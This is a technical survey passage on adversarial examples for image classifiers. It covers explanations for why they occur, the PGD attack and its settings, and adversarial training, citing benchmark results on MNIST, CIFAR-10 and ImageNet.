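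The linear explanation was also meant to account for transfer attacks. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, then the perturbation will also fool any model whose gradient points roughly the same way. On this view, different networks have similar gradients because they all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a maxout network's adversarial examples to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When both models in a comparison were wrong, the softmax classifier predicted the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The softmax classifier is linear, so its higher rate is what the explanation predicts. But the RBF network still matched more than half the time, with nine wrong digits to choose from. Goodfellow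 and colleagues took this to mean that the RBF network is partly linear, but it could also mean that some digits are easy to confuse.

### Tilted boundaries

The argument from dimension is incomplete because adding pixels increases the score itself as well as the change in the score, provided that weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed this out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both machines had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations with $\ell_2$ lengths of 4.6 and 31, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels gave the attacker no real advantage.

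Despite this objection, high dimension explains why an attack does much more harm than random noise of the same size, but not why such a small attack succeeds.

Not every linear classifier has adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, so the image ends up belonging to the other class. They also noted that the perturbation that fools logistic regression on 3s and 7s is plainly visible and looks like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the perturbations that fool deep networks look like faint static.

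Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. Suppose each image has two values. The first is $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and the second is always 0. The score $x_1$ separates the classes, and its boundary is at distance 1 from every image. The score $x_1 + 100 x_2$ gives every image the same label, but its boundary passes within about 0.01 of each one, since lowering the second value by 0.01 cancels a first value of $+1$. Because the second value is 0 in every ordinary test image, a boundary can tilt until it almost touches the data without lowering test accuracy.

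The tilt depended on regularisation, the penalty that keeps a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s at seven penalty strengths. As the penalty weakened, the angle between the machine's weights and the line joining the two class averages rose from about 4 degrees to about 83. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With the weakest penalties, the machines overfitted, and their adversarial perturbations became faint and noisy like those of deep networks. Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks overfit in a similar, nonlinear way. They did not offer a solution, and even for linear classifiers, the penalty stopped helping once they rescaled the pixels in standard ways before training.

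### Counting the linear pieces

Networks built from the usual components are piecewise linear. The space of images divides into regions, and within each one the logits are exactly linear functions of the pixels. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) describe an algorithm that finds every border between regions along a straight line. They ran it on the line from an image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified, and on lines in random directions.

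The line between an original image and its FGSM version crossed many linear regions, although the two images would share one region if the linear explanation were literally true. For a normally trained network, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a random line (interquartile range 0.99 to 1.76). The slope could stay nearly the same across many regions, but the gradient along the FGSM line differed from the gradient at its start by more than 250% on average.

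This refutes the claim that a network is linear over the distance of an attack. FGSM still changed the label on those lines, because a gradient can point in a harmful direction without describing how the network behaves all the way along it. Another of their results is more damaging to the linear explanation. Robustly trained networks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input, whereas if excessive linearity were the fault, they should be less linear than ordinary networks.

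### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes written as $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

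$$\text{useful: } \; \mathbb{E}\left[y \, f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \, f(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any such features it finds, whether or not people can see them.

A classifier can gain accuracy by using a feature that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose each image has two independent, normally distributed values. The first averages $\pm 1$ depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only $\pm 0.01$, but with a standard deviation of 0.005. The sign of the second value alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time, against 84.1% for the first. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights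 of 1 and 400, and it is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.02 can flip the sign of the second value's average, and accuracy falls to about 9%. The boundary is tilted here too, but the tilt isn't overfitting because it improves accuracy on new images.

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and then altered every training image. For each image they chose a target class and ran a 100-step attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 to make the network prefer that class. They then relabelled the image as the target class, so to a person the new training set looks mislabelled, with a clear picture of a frog labelled "horse", for example. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

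With targets chosen at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. A second version controlled for the possibility that the attack had added a visible trace of the target class to the images. The target was always the next class in the list, so every frog was labelled "horse". A network that learned from what people see would then call test frogs horses and get almost everything wrong, but the new network was right 43.7% of the time. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

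So the perturbations carried information about the target class that also applies to unmodified photographs. Neither overfitting nor the linear explanation predicts this. The result also suggests that attacks transfer because two networks trained on the same kind of data learn many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools both. This would explain why the MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues shared adversarial examples even though they had no training images in common. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transfer attacks from the original network.

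They also ran the reverse experiment, filtering out the fragile features. For each training image, they adjusted a random image until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the adjusted images gave a network with 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% accuracy under attack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. On the original images, accuracy under the same attack was 0% with ordinary training and 70.9% with adversarial training.

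### Bugs as well as features

The title of that paper overstates its result, and the paper comes close to acknowledging this in a footnote. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but hardly any others, and showed that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both the original experiment and Nakkiran's on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary adversarial examples with false labels gave test accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for the next class in the list, in reasonable agreement with the original results. Nakkiran's attack pushes one network towards the target while holding a group of similar networks to the true label. Training on those examples gave 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing.

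Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs", errors specific to one set of weights. The small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training restored the true label for about 86% of them, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label.

To see how common bugs are, they attacked a network and checked whether the altered images also affected four copies trained from different random starts. In the table, a successful attack counts as a bug if it moved the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes.

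| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy of an ordinary network under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, almost everything a standard attack finds in an ordinary network is shared with its copies. Bugs still exist at that size, since Crawford and colleagues made theirs at 16/255 by searching for them, but following the gradient usually doesn't find them. In an adversarially trained network, however, bugs still made up 36.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255.

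In tests by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on the filtered images kept only 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, while the adversarially trained one kept 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on the network trained on filtered images again worked on its copies, which suggests that it had built new fragile features from images that were supposed to contain none. If so, fragility depends on how a network processes the data as well as on the data itself, and the claim that adversarial examples come from the dataset needs to be qualified.

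### Crowded representations and oversized classes

None of this explains why networks can represent fragile features so easily. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose an answer from research on the inner workings of networks, where a feature is a direction in the activations of a hidden layer. A layer of 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent 100 features if few are active at once, by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It causes interference, in which each active feature also registers faintly as others. The interference is small on normal images, but an attacker can slightly activate many features that all overlap with the same target, and their faint contributions add up, as those of pixels do in the linear explanation.

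In small artificial networks of that size, Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often the features occurred. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, except when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in its last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. They know of no way to control superposition in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability comes from it.

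Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each class, they take the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence and estimate its dimension, the number of independent directions in which it extends. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. They argue that if the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, every picture of a dog must lie close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust.

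The sampling method may itself produce part of that correlation. Salvatore and colleagues sample a region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident enough. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. A high dimension estimate could then result from the region being close to every input, whereas in the theory high dimension causes that closeness.

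## Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces FGSM's single full-size step with many small ones. The attacker recomputes the gradient before each step and, if the step takes the perturbation outside the allowed set, projects it back. Most robustness evaluations still begin with PGD, and many stronger attacks are modified versions of it. The name is slightly misleading because the attack increases the loss rather than lowering it.

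### The algorithm

The attacker fixes a budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps, then does the following for each image $x$ with true label $y$.

1. Choose a random perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means drawing each entry uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and keeping the pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$ at the perturbed image.
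3. Add to $\delta$ the step of size $\alpha$ that raises the loss fastest.
4. If $\delta$ now exceeds the budget, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest perturbation that doesn't.
5. Clip the pixel values of $x + \delta$ to between 0 and 1.
6. Go back to item 2 until the steps run out.
7. Restart from a new random perturbation, as often as time allows. The image counts as robust only if no run changes the label.

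The steepest step $s$ is FGSM's step for the same norm, with size $\alpha$ instead of $\epsilon$. Chan (2020), in lecture slides, derives the $\ell_\infty$ step by solving FGSM's linear problem again at each new image. The solutions for the two usual norms are

$$s_\infty = \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad s_2 = \alpha \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The projections are also simple. Under $\ell_\infty$ the attacker cuts each entry back to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and under $\ell_2$ the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$:

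$$\Pi_\infty(\delta)_i = \min(\epsilon, \max(-\epsilon, \delta_i)), \qquad \Pi_2(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.03$, for example, projection changes the perturbation $(0.03, 0.04)$ to $(0.03, 0.03)$ under $\ell_\infty$ and $(0.018, 0.024)$ under $\ell_2$. The $\ell_1$ norm needs a different projection step. Projecting and then clipping the pixel values gives the nearest allowed image for $\ell_\infty$, and an allowed image that may not be quite the nearest for $\ell_2$.

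*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) sets out a general version of PGD that keeps the best perturbation found so far, since the last one in a run isn't always the best. This version can stop as soon as the label changes.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the repeated gradient-sign step in their 2016 paper *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They mainly wanted to know whether adversarial images still fool a network after being printed and photographed, and many did. They needed a stronger attack than FGSM, so they used the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, moves every pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 brightness scale, and clips the result to the $\epsilon$-neighbourhood of the original after each iteration. They set the number of iterations to the smaller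 of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ measured on the same scale. For $\epsilon = 8$, this gives 10 iterations, enough to reach the edge of the allowed set with little computation.

They compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget had little further effect until $\epsilon$ passed 32. Accuracy came close to zero only near 128, where the noise hides the picture from people too. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below 48. A targeted version, which steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

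The PGD algorithm of Mądry and colleagues adds little to this. Carlini and colleagues call the two attacks nearly identical apart from the random start, and the projection goes back at least to the 2013 attack of Biggio and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues contributed a way to use the attack in training, as the inner maximisation of a min-max objective, and experiments on how well it maximises the loss.

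### A worked example

Take an image with only two values, far enough from 0 and 1 that clipping never matters, and suppose that the loss rises with the perturbation $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ as

$$L = \delta_1 + \delta_2 - 40\,\delta_2^2, \qquad \nabla L = (1, \; 1 - 80\,\delta_2).$$

Raising $\delta_1$ always helps the attacker, but raising $\delta_2$ helps only up to 0.0125. The budget is $\epsilon = 0.03$ in $\ell_\infty$. Both entries of the gradient are positive at the original image, so FGSM sets both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to 0.03. This overshoots the best value of $\delta_2$ and gives a loss of 0.024.

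PGD with $\alpha = 0.02$, started from zero to keep the arithmetic simple, goes as follows.

| Step | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | Loss | Signs of the gradient there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $+$, $+$ |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.024 | $+$, $-$ |
| 2 | 0.03 (cut back from 0.04) | 0 | 0.030 | $+$, $+$ |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.034 | $+$, $-$ |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.030 | $+$, $+$ |

From here the attack alternates between $(0.03, 0.02)$ and $(0.03, 0)$ forever. Its best loss, 0.034, is well above FGSM's 0.024 but below the true maximum of 0.03625 at $(0.03, 0.0125)$. Every step changes $\delta_2$ by 0.02, so the attack keeps jumping over the maximum. Halving the step size to 0.01 lets it reach $(0.03, 0.01)$, with a loss of 0.036. A different starting point can help as much. From $(0, -0.007)$, steps of 0.02 lead to $(0.03, 0.013)$, where the loss is 0.03624.

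### Many maxima of similar height

This example has a single maximum, but the loss of a real network has many, and an attack that climbs from one starting point could stop at a low one. Before 2017 some researchers had concluded that the maximisation was intractable and used the linear approximation instead. Mądry and colleagues tested this conclusion by running PGD from random points around MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

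In one experiment, they ran PGD 20 times around the same image and plotted the loss after each step. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and levelled off after a few steps. It levelled off at a far lower value on adversarially trained networks than on normally trained ones. In another experiment, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and continued until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers.

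The runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ignoring the limits on pixel values, random points are an $\ell_2$ distance of about $\epsilon\sqrt{2d/3} \approx 1.42$ apart, while the corners furthest apart are 3.48 from each other. The angles between the maxima were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM's direction is only one of many that work.

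Results from an attack that doesn't use gradients also suggest that the maxima are scattered. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a search that raises one randomly chosen value at a time and undoes the change if the objective falls. The search found different successful perturbations when run with 1,000 random seeds on each image.

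### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses the gradient of the loss but not its curvature. Because the final losses clustered tightly, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack will find significantly higher maxima than PGD. If they are right, a network that resists PGD would also resist other first-order attacks. They compare this with cryptography, where researchers consider only attackers with limited computing time. Since nearly all machine learning relies on first-order methods, they think resisting these attacks would be useful even if other kinds existed.

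The experiments show that different runs of PGD reach about the same loss on these networks, but not that this loss is close to the highest possible. All 100,000 runs take the same kind of step on the same loss function, so they could all miss the same higher maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima may exist, and claim only that first-order methods have trouble finding them. Their other evidence is that networks trained against PGD also resisted the other attacks tested, but the main alternative among their white-box attacks was also PGD, with a different loss function.

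Perturbations with similar losses can get different labels, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the label of an image near the decision boundary. Robust accuracy depends on whether any allowed perturbation crosses that boundary. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, using 20 random starts instead of one lowered the measured accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. Raising the number of steps from 40 to 100 as well lowered it to 89.3%.

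Taken literally, the conjecture is false, unless "significantly" is read loosely. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on the same group's networks with seven fixed step sizes, adding part of the previous step to each new one. With every fixed step size, the loss levelled off below what a version with automatic step sizes reached. In practice, the conjecture has held up rather well on the networks it was based on. Mądry and colleagues published two of them as a public challenge, with accuracies under PGD of 89.6% on MNIST and 45.2% on CIFAR-10. By 2019, Gowal and colleagues had used up to 1.8 million gradient steps per image and lowered these only to 88.2% and 44.0%.

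For other networks, the success of PGD can depend on its starting point. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that add a penalty on the logits during training and need little extra computation. For a network trained with clean logit pairing, they plotted the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs on single MNIST images. A loss above 2.3 guarantees a wrong label, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and one of the other nine must have more. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss that high. The table shows the accuracy they measured on 1,000 MNIST images at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

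| Training | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The table shows that the clustering depends on the network, and that one PGD run with standard settings can overestimate robust accuracy by more than 60 points. It doesn't contradict the conjecture about gradient attacks in general, because the attack that broke these defences was also PGD.

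### How the settings change the result

The number of steps and the step size together limit how far an attack can move each pixel value. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a value that starts at one edge of its range has to travel $2\epsilon$ to reach the other. The standard MNIST attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, a total of 0.4, but the range is 0.6 wide, so some values can't reach the opposite edge. With 100 steps they can, which may be part of the reason the longer attack did better on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

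Steps that are too large cause the cycling in the worked example, which is also common in real networks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve robust networks with steps of $\epsilon/4$ and up to 1,000 steps per image. Successful attacks typically needed two or three steps, while failed ones often ended up in a loop on the edge of the allowed set, in the simplest case between two points. A perturbation that occurs twice must lead to the same sequence again, so they stopped the attack at the first repeat. On ten of the networks, this cut gradient computations by between 42% and 96% without changing the measured accuracy, which means that as few as a few dozen of the nominal 1,000 steps can be useful.

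Croce and Hein also consider the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength, because the loss soon levels off unless the steps are tiny. In *WITCHcraft*, Goldstein, Ni and colleagues (2019) found that single runs are highly sensitive to the step size and proposed choosing it at random.

Restarts can find adversarial examples that extra steps miss. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that taking 100 steps from one start lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside test with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. That drop is larger than the test's sampling error, which is about 1.6 points for the 1,000 images used.

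The loss function matters because the attacker wants a wrong label and the cross-entropy is only a stand-in for one. Rounding can turn the tiny cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network into exact zeros, which leave the pixel values where they are. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network on which this happened to almost every entry. Dividing all its logits by a constant changes none of its labels, yet it made PGD far more effective. A common alternative is the margin loss,

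$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y,$$

which is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Over 43 networks, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with the cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss, using otherwise identical attacks.

The margin loss can also steer the search in the wrong direction. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one pixel value and three classes. Raising the value brings one wrong class closer to winning, but it can't win within the budget. Lowering the value eventually makes the other wrong class win. A run fails if it starts where the gradient favours raising the value, so two random starts succeed only 75% of the time. Gowal and colleagues instead run the attack once for each wrong class $t$, maximising $z_t - z_y$, which always succeeds in this example. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, one such set of runs did better than hundreds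 of ordinary restarts. On the MNIST network, whose logits are less linear near the test images, ordinary restarts did slightly better.

An attacker can also change the loss during a run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack was 47.1% with the cross-entropy loss, 46.6% with the margin loss, and 44.6% when the attack switched between the two.

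### Adequate settings

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps and adding steps until the curve is flat, at which point doubling the number should make no difference. They also advise varying the step size and note that at least 10 random starts have worked well in earlier research. They see little reason to limit the number of steps, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

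A flat loss curve is necessary but not sufficient to show that an attack can't do better. The attack in the worked example passes the doubling test at a loss of 0.034, and only changing the step size or start shows that it can reach a higher loss. The shape of the curve also doesn't show how robust a network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked small networks trained on pictures of clothing, using 20 steps of $\epsilon/4$ and three restarts. The loss levelled off before the last step, but the average curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies. The study was small and covered one simple design.

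The best step size and number of steps differ substantially between defences, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Gowal and colleagues found that the popular combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step of about $\epsilon/10$ was never the best choice on any network they tested over a year. They suggest tuning the step rule, step size and loss with a single start, then using the remaining computing time for restarts. Even 1,000 steps can be too few, since Carlini and colleagues mention white-box attacks that needed a million.

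## Adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training computes adversarial examples against the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify those examples correctly. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), every network that ranks high on RobustBench relies on adversarial training.

### Training on one-step attacks

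Szegedy and colleagues tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data in 2013, but each one took a slow L-BFGS search. FGSM needs only one gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could afford to compute fresh examples at every training step. Their objective gives the original image and its FGSM version equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\left(\theta, \; x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)), \; y\right)$$

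On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, adversarial training cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise left it near 90%. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the examples it misclassified.

For logistic regression, adversarial training means minimising the worst-case loss $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b) + \epsilon\|w\|_1})$ from the section on FGSM. This resembles $\ell_1$ weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. But the adversarial penalty is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the classifier has a large enough margin, while weight decay continues to penalise the weights whatever the margin. On the maxout network, even a weight decay coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of $\epsilon$, kept the training error above 5%.

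### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean images and wrote the goal as a single problem, in a form that statisticians have used since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the worst-case loss on an image is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the true class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so none of them can cause a misclassification. PGD only estimates this worst-case loss from below, so a low loss under PGD does not guarantee robustness.

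One training iteration on CIFAR-10 went as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. With the weights fixed, run PGD on each image from a random start, taking seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the average loss on the perturbed images and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

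Adversarial training does not need restarts, because each image gets a new random start on every pass through the data.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

Step 3 looks like a mistake. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it changes when they do, and the gradient ignores this. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which ignoring it is correct. Write $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$ for the worst-case loss on one image. Suppose that the allowed set is closed and bounded, that the loss has a gradient in $\theta$ which varies continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$, and that a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum. Then

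$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

Roughly, a small change in the weights shifts the best perturbation a little, but near a maximum that shift barely affects the loss.

Neural networks violate most of these conditions. Their usual components have kinks, where the gradient jumps. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, and max-pooling keeps only the largest of several values. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks have measure zero, so training will practically never land on one, which seems fair.

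PGD finds local maxima, while the theorem needs the global one. One can still apply the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the highest point. This only shows that the step lowers the worst-case loss within that smaller set, and the loss elsewhere in the ball may rise.

A more serious problem is that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. The corollary that Mądry and colleagues derive, that a step at any of these maximisers lowers it, is therefore false. For example, if a model has one weight $\theta$, currently 0, and two perturbations have losses $1 + \theta$ and $1 - \theta$, both losses equal the maximum of 1. A step against the gradient of the first loss lowers $\theta$, which raises the second loss above 1. Near-ties are probably common, since PGD typically finds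 many maxima with similar losses around an image.

The theorem therefore makes the procedure plausible but does not justify it. The steady fall in loss on adversarial examples during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 is better evidence for it.

### Why one-step training can fail

FGSM takes less computation than PGD, so it would be the more practical choice for adversarial training if it made models robust enough. Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD training on a wide CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 per pixel.

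| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples does better on attacked images than on clean ones, which is a sign of label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label by a simple fixed rule, so the network can learn to recognise traces of the label in the perturbation. Taking a small random step before FGSM hardly changed the accuracy (95.0%). A transfer attack from an ordinary network of the same design would not have exposed the failure either, since it left accuracy at 56.5%.

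Training on FGSM examples can also curve the network's loss surface. It lowers the loss at the point where FGSM lands but can leave a peak between that point and the original image, which PGD then finds with its shorter steps. In the worked example of the previous section, FGSM overshot the maximum in this way and landed where the loss was lower. At small budgets, the loss is close to linear across the allowed set, so the two attacks produce similar examples and one-step training works reasonably well.

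This collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, often comes suddenly, partway through training, and cannot be detected from clean accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM had 74.7% robust accuracy. At 12/255, it had 80.2% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy, and starting FGSM from a random point also gave 0.0%. Two modified versions of FGSM avoided the collapse at 12/255. N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the step, reached 30.2% robust accuracy. ℓp-FGSM, which replaces the sign step with the best step for a norm with finite $p$, so that values with weak gradients move less, reached 32.1%.

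Fast methods can come close to the robustness of early PGD training at the usual perturbation budget. RobustBench lists four of them on CIFAR-10 with robust accuracies between 41.5% and 44.8%, compared with 44.0% for a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. One of these fast methods uses the same backward pass to update both the pixels and the weights, so the attack adds almost no computation to that pass.

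### The networks of 2017

The table gives the accuracy of the two networks that made PGD training the standard method, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| FGSM transferred from a separately trained copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |
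| PGD transferred from that copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |
| FGSM transferred from a different design | 95.4% | not reported |
| FGSM transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | not reported | 85.6% |

These were remarkable results in 2017, though Mądry and colleagues themselves called the CIFAR-10 figure "far from satisfactory".

The MNIST network is robust partly because it thresholds its input, a method that doesn't work for photographs. It uses only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three has a single non-zero weight, so it compares each pixel with a threshold. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a change of up to 0.3 rarely moves one across a well-placed threshold. Thresholding evidently isn't sufficient, because when Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled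 the networks on every test image.

The network's size also affected the results. A robust decision boundary has to separate the boxes around the images, not just the images themselves, so it needs a more complicated shape. A tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, could learn the digits in ordinary training but assigned every image to the same class under PGD training. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The extra width helped more against transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, raising accuracy from 57.7% to 64.2%.

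### What has raised the scores

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, so its results can be used to compare later progress. These are its figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or very slightly less.

| Main change | Published | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES loss | 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Extra unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
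| Early stopping | 2020 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million generated images, larger network | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks also differ in size and in many training details, so the gap between two rows doesn't measure the effect of one change.

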